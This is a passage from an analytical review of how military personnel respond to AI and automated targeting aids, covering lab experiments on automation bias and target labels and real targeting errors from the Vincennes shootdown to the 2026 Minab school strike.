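In the largest experiments with military personnel, reported in *Black Box Warfare*, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) built a close replica of an AI system used in targeting. Across two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel received intelligence from either the machine or human officers and considered whether to approve strikes.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property). Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. He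 thinks legal scholars have too often assumed that people will rubber-stamp whatever a machine proposes.

These results are evidence against the idea that people approve a recommendation just because it is labeled as coming from a machine. They don't show how often soldiers accept wrong recommendations. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the key question as whether decision-makers defer more to intelligence from AI or from human analysts. The answer would show how much more often they approve one than the other, but they could still be approving both too often.

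In an invented example, officers review 100 targets from human analysts and 100 from a machine, and 20 in each set are invalid. They approve 85% of the human-sourced targets (70 of the 80 valid ones and 15 of the 20 invalid ones) and 75% of the machine's (60 valid and 15 invalid). Comparing approval rates by source would show a ten-point aversion to the machine. But the officers approve three-quarters of the invalid targets from both sources, and their suspicion of the machine only leads them to reject ten more valid ones.

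Explanations could close this gap with or without improving the officers' decisions. If the officers approved ten more of the machine's valid targets, their decisions would improve. If they approved five more valid targets and the remaining five invalid ones, the two approval rates would still match, but every invalid target would have been approved. *Black Box Warfare* says in its abstract that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation of the machine's recommendations. That may be right, but equal approval rates can't establish it. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, a fuller display made people agree more often with both the AI's right and wrong verdicts.

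"Algorithm aversion" may also be the wrong name for the soldiers' caution, because the caution may have been justified. A soldier who has heard that targeting software makes mistakes, or who knows that a human officer can answer questions about a source, has a reason to treat advice from the two differently. When a strike would kill many civilians, the law requires asking for better evidence before approving it. Approving the same strike more readily because a human officer proposed it may be harder to defend than the caution.

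Individual attitudes may also have mattered. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the paper, lists vengefulness towards the adversary, being male and conservative politics among the factors that raised approval rates. This is weak evidence, but if the comment reports the paper correctly, who reviews a target can affect the decision independently of their trust in the machine.

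The aircraft task can be used to compare human and machine advisers when some of the advice is known to be wrong. Cadets and the civilians of similar age and education changed their answers slightly more often for an AI than for a human analyst, but the differences were not statistically significant. Holbrook's experiments had no human adviser, so some of the deference in them may be a response to any confident second opinion, human or machine.

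### Orders from a computer voice

*To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (Camacho, Bolton and colleagues, 2023) reports a small experiment for the US Army that examined orders instead of advice. The army wants future fighting vehicles to need a crew of only two, so a machine may take over some of the talking. Fourteen people (five students, five officer trainees and four serving soldiers) decided whether to fire at drones and armed robots in 54 short scenarios. A person, a small humanoid robot and a computer voice took turns giving the orders. The researchers warned participants that an order might be wrong and told them to use their own judgement.

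Participants identified the enemy correctly at least 98% of the time and correctly decided whether to fire 93% to 97% of the time, whatever the source of the order. With scores that high and only four soldiers, the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference between sources. The workload findings are also unhelpful because workload under the robot's orders was the lowest according to the abstract but the highest according to a passage in the results.

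The soldiers and officer trainees waited to hear the whole order before they fired, while the students mostly ignored the orders and shot as they saw fit. All the soldiers said they had recognised when not to shoot, but some shot anyway. One correctly identified an enemy fighter and fired even though the fighter was unarmed and so not a proper target. These shots may have been slips, and nothing links them specifically to a computer's order. But they show that someone can identify a target correctly and still make the wrong decision about firing, so an aid that improves identification may not prevent every wrongful shot.

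Military habit could also have opposing effects. People who have learned to wait for an order will hear a warning that comes at the end of it, but they may be slower to act on their own doubts when the order is wrong. An experiment with more soldiers, and enough wrong orders to count the errors, could separate these effects.

### Why the results differ

How often people follow wrong advice depends heavily on what they can check. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a picture, whereas those in the easier aircraft rounds could compare what they saw with a guide. This difference fits the much lower rate of harmful reversals in the aircraft task. But the civilians had the same guide as the cadets and still followed wrong advice more than twice as often, so evidence on the screen may protect only those who know how to use it. Targeting operators also differ in what they can check.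 An operator who can see villagers filling buckets from a supposed rocket launcher can check the software's label against what they see. One who sees only a score computed from phone records is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants.

Participants in the robot and aircraft experiments did not know how accurate the adviser was. They had only a robot's statement that it could be wrong, or a sentence about testing. In Skitka's engine scenario, students who knew each source's accuracy mostly chose the better one. Plainly stating an aid's error rate on similar targets might therefore prevent some of the deference in these experiments, provided the figure is reported honestly and still applies to the current targets.

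The advisers in the two experiments were also wrong half the time, which is much worse than any system an army would want to field. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's review, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The cadets' rate of 8% may therefore underestimate the rate among officers who have watched a good system work for months.

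The effect of high stakes is harder to determine. Shereshevsky notes that people are often reluctant to trust machines when a lot is at risk, and the Israeli participants preferred human sources most strongly where a strike would do the most collateral damage. Holbrook's participants were reminded of dead children and said that they took the task seriously, but they still deferred to the robot. Perhaps high stakes make people look harder for support, so that a soldier turns to a trusted intelligence officer if one is available and listens to a robot if it is the only source of advice. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying both the stakes and the sources of help available.

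The stakes in all of these experiments were imaginary, and participants knew that researchers would look at their answers, so some may have been more careful than they would be at the end of a long shift. Reports that people hurried through reviews of Lavender's proposals would fit this possibility, though Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts were probably wrong.

These experiments also focused on individual judgement, whereas a targeting officer works under orders and procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that a force can instruct its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such an instruction may approve an invalid target without being personally biased towards machines. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory, where researchers could change the standing instructions and see whether a team member's doubts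 still stop a strike.

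## Experiments on labels and warnings that a target is not valid

Researchers have studied machine advice about what a target is, or whether to strike it, far more than warnings that a proposed target is invalid. No published experiment appears to give operators an explicit invalid-target alert and vary whether it is right, wrong or missing. The evidence comes from related aids, mainly labels that name what a person is carrying and devices that mark friendly soldiers.

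Some related studies involve civilians. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. The experiment tested whether an AI's "moral behavior" affected the cadets' choices. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prevel and Caspar, 2024) presents a method for studying how autonomous systems affect moral decisions and people's sense of control. These questions differ from whether an operator heeds a correct warning and dismisses a false one.

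### The Australian experiments

The closest test, at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, began with a pilot study in 2023. *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield* (Molloy, Huybers and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan for role players to act out scenes containing weapons and protected symbols. An operator would watch through the camera of a disabled remote weapon and decide whether to press the fire button. The software was Athena AI, a commercial system that draws boxes around objects and names them. *Gunning for an edge* (McLaughlin, 2023) reports that it can also mark a red cross or red crescent and recognise raised hands.

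Cadets worked without the software on one day and with it on the next. The pilot suggested that labels had some influence on their decisions, but other factors, such as practice, could also explain the difference between the two days. The team recommended a more controlled experiment and ran it in 2024.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes the experiment with 81 officer cadets. Each cadet played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance party from 500 metres away and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each. The gunner could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and the briefing warned that civilians in the area also carried weapons. In the first series of clips, someone came out of a cabin with a rifle or a long-lens camera, in military or civilian clothes. In the second, a man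 or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Shooting counted as correct if the person held a rifle or gun, and holding fire counted as correct if the person held a camera or phone.

The researchers added labels that imitated Athena's. A third of the clips had correct labels, a third had incorrect ones and a third had none. In August, 54 cadets saw clear footage. The labels seemed to make no difference, so in September the researchers showed darker, blurrier footage to another 27.

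The clips did not vary protected symbols or gestures of surrender, so the experiment did not test the labels most like an invalid-target alert. Of the labels it did test, a correct label on the camera is the most similar, because the gunner learns from it that an apparent weapon is harmless.

Labels had no statistically significant effect in either series, whether the footage was clear or blurred. With clear footage, cadets decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with incorrect ones. With blurred footage the figures were 69.4%, 66.7% and 72.2%, so the cadets did best when the labels were wrong. (The paper assigns these figures to the first series, but they average to the overall rates for both.)

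### How often cadets shot people with cameras

The paper describes the scenes as generally straightforward, but its results table shows that one kind of scene was very hard. The table gives its estimates in log-odds, a scale on which the effects of different factors add up. A total of x corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−x). For the first series in clear footage, the starting value is 0.84. A rifle adds 1.72 and a camera subtracts 1.72. With clothing and labels at their average, this gives:

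- rifle: 0.84 + 1.72 = 2.56, or 93% correct decisions
- camera: 0.84 − 1.72 = −0.88, or 29% correct decisions

Cadets therefore shot about 71% of the people holding a camera. The same calculation gives the rest of this table.

| Person in the clip is holding | Shot in clear footage | Shot in blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle | 93% | 82% |
| Long-lens camera | 71% | 86% |
| Gun | 96% | 98% |
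| Phone | 6% | 13% |

In the blurred footage, participants were at least as likely to shoot someone with a camera as someone with a rifle. The team's summary for the army, the Australian Army Research Centre's *Promotion of OP 40*, acknowledges that many shot the person with the camera, and tentatively concludes that they mistook the long lens for the rifle shown in other clips.

The raw rates are consistent with the model. In the first series of clips, cadets decided correctly 61.1% of the time when the footage was clear and 49.0% of the time, no better than chance, when it was blurred.

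One passage in the paper seems to contradict this. It reports that, in clear footage, cadets decided correctly 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% when they should have shot, and concludes that they hesitated to pull the trigger. Those figures average to the overall rate of 77.6% only if holding fire was correct in about 32% of the clips, but the study was designed so that it was correct in half.

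The figure's caption suggests a better reading, because it divides the results by what the cadet decided. Cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they held fire and 68.9% of the time when they fired. On this reading, they were too ready to shoot, firing in about 68% of clips although only half contained a threat. They wrongly held fire only about eight times in 648 decisions, so nearly all of the 126 or so errors in the first series must have been shots at people with cameras.

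The clips of people holding cameras are the most useful part of the experiment for judging a warning, because most cadets mistakenly shot and so needed one. Correct labels did not prevent this mistake. According to the model, cadets viewing clear footage shot 71% of camera-holders when the label was correct, 73% when it was incorrect and 68% when there was no label.

### What the null result leaves open

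In the first series with clear footage, cadets made about 108 decisions under each label condition, and only half of those concerned a camera. With so few observations, the series could have missed a large effect.

The label estimates for these clips have standard errors of 0.21. In a balanced design with three conditions, the difference between any two has a standard error about 1.7 times as large, or 0.36, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.71 on either side of the estimated difference. For the camera clips, correct labels could have led cadets to hold fire anywhere from 17% to 46% of the time, compared with an estimated 32% without labels. The results are therefore compatible with correct labels reducing decisions to shoot by as much as 14 percentage points or increasing them by as much as 15.

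The blurred clips are even less informative. By the model's estimate, cadets held fire on 9% of camera-holders when there was no label and 16% when the label was correct, but the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%.

The result closest to a label effect also came from the blurred clips. In the first series, the estimate for having no label was about 1.8 standard errors below average. The effect of clothing in clear footage was also 1.8 standard errors from zero, but the results table marks only the clothing effect as significant at the 5% level. Neither passes the usual two-sided test, but if clothing counts as significant, the lack of a label should too. Chance is a more likely explanation than any label helping by drawing attention to the object, because incorrect labels did slightly better than correct ones.

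The model also assumes that a label changes the odds of a correct decision by the same factor whether the person is holding a rifle or a camera. A correct label encourages the gunner to shoot if the object is a rifle and to hold fire if it is a camera. In Holbrook's game, participants were more willing to call off a strike on a machine's advice than to launch one. The Australian experiment could show whether cadets share that tendency, but the published analysis combines rifle and camera labels. Analysing the camera clips separately would give a more direct answer, but it would still be imprecise.

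### Why the labels had so little influence

Half of the labels were wrong, so they carried no information, like the opinions of Holbrook's random robot. The best response was to ignore them. If labels were right 80% of the time, a cadet who was 80% confident that an object was a rifle should become only 50% confident after seeing a "camera" label. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest using labels with 80% reliability in future experiments.

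Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the instructions warned the cadets that labels could be wrong. Many cadets said that they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. Because the clips were in random order, most would have seen a mistake within their first two labels.

Dobos and colleagues doubt that the warning is the whole explanation. They suggest that people prefer what they see themselves to second-hand information, especially from an unfamiliar technology. The cadets were confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones, and were more confident with the blurred footage than with the clear footage. Their confidence may explain why they discounted the labels, but it is also a concern, because a warning has to persuade cadets who are sure that a camera is a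 rifle.

After each clip, cadets said how the labels had affected them. In clear footage with correct labels, 51.8% reported no effect, 29.1% a positive one and 19.1% a negative one. Reports of an effect were more common with blurred footage, where 37.7% found correct labels helpful and 45.2% found incorrect ones harmful. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely more on labels when they can see less. But they note that cadets tended to rate a label positively when it agreed with them. The answers may therefore reflect whether cadets agreed with the labels more than how the labels influenced them.

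Some cadets complained that the clips were too slow to create any urgency and that the enemy's behavior was obviously hostile. Others said they focused on body language because they thought software would struggle to interpret it. The labels might have had more influence if the gunners had had less time or the targets' movements had been less revealing.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about labels that are usually right. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the ethical worry about vision AI is premature and that some of the optimism may be unfounded. Their results give good reason to test both views but are too imprecise to weaken either very much.

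Vision labels are one form of automatic target recognition, in which software detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) tested a detector with 22 US Army drone operators. It alerted them to possible targets, which they then had to verify. The detector was 90% accurate with 10% false positives for some operators, and 70% accurate with 30% false positives for others.

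The researchers expected a clear difference in trust between the two groups but did not find one. One possible reason is that operators need many alerts to notice the difference in the systems' false positive rates. In ten alerts, the better system would produce about one false positive and the worse one about three, and chance could easily hide that gap.

The most tired operators seemed to trust the accurate system more, and the inaccurate one less, than their colleagues did. However, dividing 22 people by system and by three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four per group, so this difference may be due to chance. The detector also helped operators find targets, so even a clear result would not show how they respond to a warning to hold fire.

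### Aids that mark friendly soldiers

Friendly soldiers are also invalid targets, and armies have worked for decades on warnings against firing at them. *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*, from the US military news service DVIDS, describes a device that lines up with a weapon and sends a query to whatever the weapon is pointing at. A target that replies is identified as friendly, and one that doesn't is "unknown". Another aid, blue force tracking, shows the positions of friendly soldiers on a map.

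Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested two decision aids with 24 people in a first-person simulation. Participants played an infantry soldier and tried to shoot only enemies, with no aid, with a query device on the rifle that lit up for a friend, or with a hand-held tracker. Both aids significantly reduced the share of friends they shot. Both also raised the share of enemies they shot, which was already high without an aid. The two aids were about equally effective.

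This is much better evidence for warnings than the Australian experiment, at least for warnings that work properly. The aids reduced wrongful shootings without making participants miss more enemies. They also gave participants information they could not get by looking at the target, because the reply came from a friendly soldier's transmitter. A label on a blurry camera image is drawn from the same picture the gunner is already watching. An aid for protecting civilians would need another separate source of information, since civilians do not carry transmitters that respond to a signal from a rifle.

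In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police officers fired live ammunition at friendly and enemy targets while wearing goggles that let in different amounts of light. Their rifles carried an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. As expected, both visibility and the aid's reliability affected how often they fired on friendly targets. Neither had a significant effect on how many enemy targets they missed, but with only 12 participants, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

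Marking friendly forces can also make soldiers attack sooner. In *Blue force tracking for dismounted soldiers*, Ho, Tombu and colleagues (2018) had 36 participants lead a section in a simulation to support another force under attack. Those with tracking engaged the enemy sooner. This is useful if the marks are right, but it leaves soldiers less time to notice that a mark is missing.

### When no signal is taken as permission

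A device that identifies friends can mislead a soldier when it detects none. In Bryant and Smith's first experiment, an unlit lamp on the rifle meant "not a friend". "Unknown" would be a more cautious reading, because a friend's transmitter may be broken, blocked or missing. A soldier who treats the unlit lamp as proof of an enemy is therefore relying on weak evidence from the aid.

Suppose a soldier meets 40 enemies and 40 friends, and the device gets a reply from 95% of the friends. It gets no reply from the enemies or the other two friends, so about 95% of the people who don't reply are enemies. If 20 civilians are also present, they don't reply either. Enemies then make up only about 65% of those who don't reply, and 20 of the other 22 are civilians. The device still recognises friends equally well, but the lack of a reply is a much weaker reason to fire.

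Bryant and Smith came close to measuring this effect. When in doubt, participants tended to hold fire if they had no aid or the query device, but tended to shoot if they had the tracker. They apparently assumed that a figure who did not match any friendly position on the map was an enemy, which was sensible because the tracker was accurate and the simulation contained no civilians.

In the second experiment, the same inference could lead participants to shoot friends. Another 24 participants used a tracker that showed friendly positions either immediately or after a ten-second delay. With the delay, when a friend had just walked round a corner, the map still showed the friend's old position and showed nothing where the participant now saw a figure. The delay significantly increased the share of friends that participants shot, but did not significantly change the share of enemies they shot.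 Participants strongly tended to shoot, whether or not the researchers had told them about the delay.

These experiments are good evidence that people can treat a missing "friend" signal as permission to fire, and that a general warning about the aid's weakness may not stop them. They do not show how much worse a delayed tracker is than no tracker, because the second experiment did not test participants without an aid.

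More specific information may work better. In a 2009 study by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 24 people used a simulated identification aid whose reliability varied. The half who knew its reliability adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than the other half. One possible reason is that soldiers can use a stated reliability to decide how much weight to give the aid, but cannot work out from a delay in seconds how likely an unmarked figure is to be a friend.

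Tests with only friends and enemies also leave out civilians, the people most likely to suffer from this mistake. Bryant (2012), in *Impact of civilians on the effectiveness of blue force tracking*, therefore added civilians to the simulation, noting that their presence could make tracking less useful.

Vision software can create the same problem, since it can label only objects in its library. An unfamiliar type of ambulance may get no label, just as an ordinary lorry might not. An operator who has often seen the software mark ambulances could take the missing label as a sign that the vehicle is not an ambulance.

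The unlabelled clips in the Australian experiment did not test whether a missing label makes people more likely to shoot, because they had no labels at all. The cadets therefore had no reason to think that the software had checked the person and found nothing protected. A direct test would show people the same invalid target with no software and with software that labels other things in the scene but misses the target. If people shot more often in the second case, the missing label would be the cause. The difference could then be measured separately for software that rarely misses invalid targets and software that often does.

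### Tools that warn about civilians

Tools that can flag civilians already exist. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes two from Palantir, the company behind Maven. The first, the Collateral Concern Check Framework, searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, homes and other places where civilians may be. It always uses the global No Strike List. The user can add other sources and chooses how far from the target to search and how many times to repeat the check during planning.

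Widening the search increases the number of warnings, as lowering an alert's threshold does. Doubling the search distance quadruples the area covered, which produces about four times as many flags where such buildings are evenly spread. In a dense city, a wide search could flag almost every target, and operators would learn little from any one warning.

This check also differs from an alert that the target itself is invalid. When a school is 200 metres from an arms depot, the force has to judge whether a strike on the depot would cause excessive harm. If the school is listed at the target's own coordinates, the force may be about to attack a school. Both could appear as civilian sites within the search area, so a useful display would make the difference obvious, because the second case calls for a much stronger response.

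The other tool, Target Workbench, has optional AI functions that look for signs of civilians in unstructured material, such as photographs, videos, social media posts and reports from aid workers. A user confirms or rejects each finding, and the collateral check can then use the confirmed ones. Many of these sources are newer than the No Strike List and independent of it, so they could help when an alert and a target list share the same outdated records. But a hurried user can reject a correct warning before anyone else sees it.

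Palantir's engineers demonstrated these tools at a trade exhibition in 2025. Such a demonstration shows only that a tool can find some civilian sites, and the magazine's account gives no hit rate, false-alarm rate or comparison of decisions made with and without the tools. The Australian papers do not provide this information for Athena AI, because the researchers chose which labels would be wrong instead of measuring the software's own mistakes.

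Commanders may also decide not to use such tools when the pace is fastest. David Deptula, a retired US general who supports using them, told the magazine that they would not apply to a war with China, where targets could number in the thousands a day and many would be far from civilians. An unnamed Pentagon official replied that speed raises the risk to civilians, and that enemy jamming could divert weapons from military targets to civilian ones. A warning about a target's surroundings would not prevent jamming from sending a weapon astray, but planners could use it to identify the targets where a stray weapon would be most likely to hit civilians.

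## Real targeting errors in which a warning was rejected, missing or never delivered

Demonstrations and laboratory tasks leave out most of the conditions that make a warning easy to ignore in a war. Inquiries into real mistakes cover some of these conditions, because investigators reconstruct what the equipment displayed, what the crew could have checked and how long they had. The best-known cases range from an airliner hit over the Persian Gulf in 1988 to a school hit in southern Iran in 2026.

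### An airliner mistaken for a fighter

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar tracks with identification signals. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, compared the crew's recollections with the ship's data tapes. Aegis had tracked an aircraft that was climbing steadily and sending a transponder code of the kind airliners use, but several of the crew had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

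Flight 655 took off about seven minutes before the Vincennes fired its missiles. The captain, Will Rogers, had roughly three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. A petty officer looked for the aircraft in a schedule of commercial flights but missed Flight 655, which had left 27 minutes late. Radio challenges brought no reply, and most went out on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor. One officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers acknowledged the remark and went ahead with the engagement.

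The crew's belief that the airliner was an F-14 seems to have begun with a machine reading, so Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita are only partly right to treat the case as one of bias against automation. An operator had aimed the identification equipment at the airliner near the airfield and did not move the aim point as the airliner flew on. The equipment then probably picked up a military code from another aircraft on the ground. The crew accepted this one misleading signal and overlooked the correct data that contradicted it.

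Fogarty concluded that stress and expectation led some of the crew to distort what they saw until it fitted an attack. The report called this "scenario fulfillment". The crew were under fire for the first time, and intelligence had told them to expect trouble around the American holiday on 4 July. The year before, an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on another US ship, the Stark.

Critics blamed the displays instead. The large screens in the control room showed where an aircraft was and where it was heading, but not its altitude. To learn whether it was climbing, someone had to compare successive readings on a small screen. Two ships had also briefly given the airliner different track numbers, and the number that dropped out of use went to a distant US Navy aircraft that was descending. Anyone who called up the old number would have seen that aircraft's falling altitude.

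Both explanations could be true, since a tired or frightened person is more likely to misread a display that needs arithmetic. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides judged the same aircraft to be no threat. This slightly favours the psychological explanation, because the Sides was not in the gun battle, but its crew also had different equipment. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, but recommended that the navy consider showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

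Aegis did not warn the crew that the target might be civilian. A person could have worked that out from the system's data, but almost nobody did in the few minutes available. The only explicit warning came from a person, and it was correct but did not change the outcome.

### Friendly aircraft classified as missiles

Fifteen years later, crews of the Patriot air-defence system made the opposite mistake and trusted incorrect computer classifications. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery.

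The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. They sent an identification query and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without the aircrew knowing. The missing reply then contributed to the decision to fire, as it did for some participants in the friend-identification experiments.

The board also found that the computer was wrong because its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were generic, covering many types from around the world, and a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the traffic around them. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised recognising generic threats more than spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had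 waited, the aircraft would probably have changed course and the computer would have reclassified it.

If the symbol had been right and the crew had waited, the missile would have hit the battery. The case does not fit the definition of a commission error well, because the crew had hardly any evidence against the machine's output, and Jovchevski and colleagues would probably not call it automation bias. The people who set the criteria and sent the battery out without its radios had far more time to think than the crew did.

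In April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, says in *Army of None* (2018) that the commander ordered the launchers to be made ready without meaning to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once they were ready. On this account, the crew had lost track of how much they had already delegated to the system, and no one accepted a recommendation to fire.

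In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. The system had faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights. A computer that mistook only one in 4,000 of those flights for a missile would have produced about ten false threats, more than the number of real ones. Patriot crews who saw an incoming missile on their screens therefore had less reason to believe it was real than their training suggested.

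The task force recommended better identification of friendly aircraft, a shared picture of the airspace, and more operator involvement in a system whose protocols were largely automatic. More operator involvement would depend on the other two changes, because an operator with more authority but the same symbol on the screen and the same minute to act would have had little basis for refusing to fire.

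### Twenty seconds for a name

The reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza describe a different kind of time pressure, because the officers reviewing targets were not in immediate danger from the people on the list. *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in April 2024 that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A related system, the Gospel, recommended buildings. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's proposals. The magazine also reported that staff had checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found the system right about 90% of the time.

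If both figures are accurate, one person could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts, and roughly 3,700 of the names would have been wrong. The report describes no alert against a proposed target, so the officer would have had only their own doubts to warn them of an error.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own rules.

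Later descriptions include more steps between a score and a strike. According to Vision of Humanity, a website on peace and conflict research, analysts received intelligence reports that drew on Lavender and the Gospel and decided whether each object qualified as a target. A more senior intelligence officer could then confirm the strike. *The Washington Post* reported in December 2024 that the rules had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, and that the military cut this to one when the war began.

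These versions conflict less than they seem to. The 20-second look could have been one stage among several, which would make it matter much less, or some units could have skipped stages that the rules required. No published inquiry appears to have traced an individual case from a Lavender score to a civilian's death, as Fogarty traced the downing of Flight 655, so the dispute is hard to settle from outside. Even if the first reports are right, they are weak evidence about how officers behave when they have time to check.

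### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The fullest account of how this happened is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to Straight Arrow News.

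Most of what is known about the American side comes from unnamed officials describing a Pentagon inquiry that was still unpublished in late October. They told Bloomberg they could share only part of it. They may also have reason to favor explanations that blame software or staffing, which reflect less badly on the officers who approved the target.

Satellite images provide independent evidence. They show the school and a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps inside one compound in 2013, and a fence and separate school entrance by 2016. By 2018, a commercial image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Anyone who had checked the label against a recent image would have had good reason to doubt it.

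One analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official database from which the United States develops targets, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in June. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. At least two systems in which analysts record remarks on imagery have historically had no connection to the database. *The New York Times* had earlier reported that the analyst told one other person.

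This warning was correct, specific and almost seven years early, but no commander had the chance to accept or reject it. Nothing known about complacency or false alarms helps explain why it failed. An officer reading the official record could not tell that a colleague had questioned the building.

Keeping such records current takes a great deal of work. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. An effort that began in 2017 to update several thousand targets in North Korea with new satellite images and other intelligence took more than a year. The Pentagon is replacing the old database with a more automated one, but the work is years behind schedule.

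### A safeguard that staff expected

The site entered Maven under its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and judge how each one served the aims of an operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes, according to people involved in the inquiry who spoke to Bloomberg. The Decoder, a technology news site, repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Those reports do not establish what part, if any, Claude played in choosing this site.

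Officials also said that some staff at Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters responsible for the attack, relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Some expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence behind a target. Bloomberg could not establish why. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

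If Maven had no such function, these staff were taking the absence of a warning as a sign that all was well when the system could not have given one. This is the worst case under the break-even rule for alerts, because the hit rate is zero and any checking that people give up is lost with no benefit in return. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government kept primary responsibility for data quality, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract provides.

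The expectation that the officials described makes an omission error plausible, but no published source identifies a check on the school that someone skipped as a result.

### Warnings that commanders set aside

CNN reported in July that there had been warnings after all. According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that old information needed to be verified again, but commanders set them aside to move quickly. Two of the sources gave the reason as "expediency", according to a later CNN story carried by the American television station KEYT.

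The retellings disagree about what form the warnings took. Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* describes messages to senior officers about the intelligence behind the target list. Straight Arrow News describes flags on some of the individual records, and says that commanders disregarded warnings about the school site in particular. An officer can act on a flag on one building by checking that building, but an officer told that much of the list is old has to choose between delaying the attack and accepting the risk.

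Even a warning on every old record may have done little to identify invalid targets, because much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until later. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets are invalid and that an age warning marks 600 records, including 18 of those 20. The warning is right about the age of all 600 records, but only 3% of the marked targets are invalid, so the warning alone would be unlikely to lead anyone to cancel all 600 strikes.

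A quick check of each record would be more feasible. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare a record with a recent image, 600 records would take 100 hours, or ten hours for a team of ten. That estimate is optimistic, given how long the work on North Korea took, and some sites would need more than an image. But the school was one of the easy sites to check, and Washington had chosen the date of the attack. Human Rights Watch's objection to using self-imposed haste as an excuse therefore applies fairly strongly here.

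The sources' explanation also differs from the cry-wolf effect. Commanders who doubt an alert may come to trust it if it produces fewer false alarms, but these commanders seem to have believed the warnings, or at least had no reason to doubt them. One source told CNN that the information was "obviously old". According to this account, the commanders knew that nobody had verified the targets recently and approved them anyway, so a more accurate alert might not have changed their decision.

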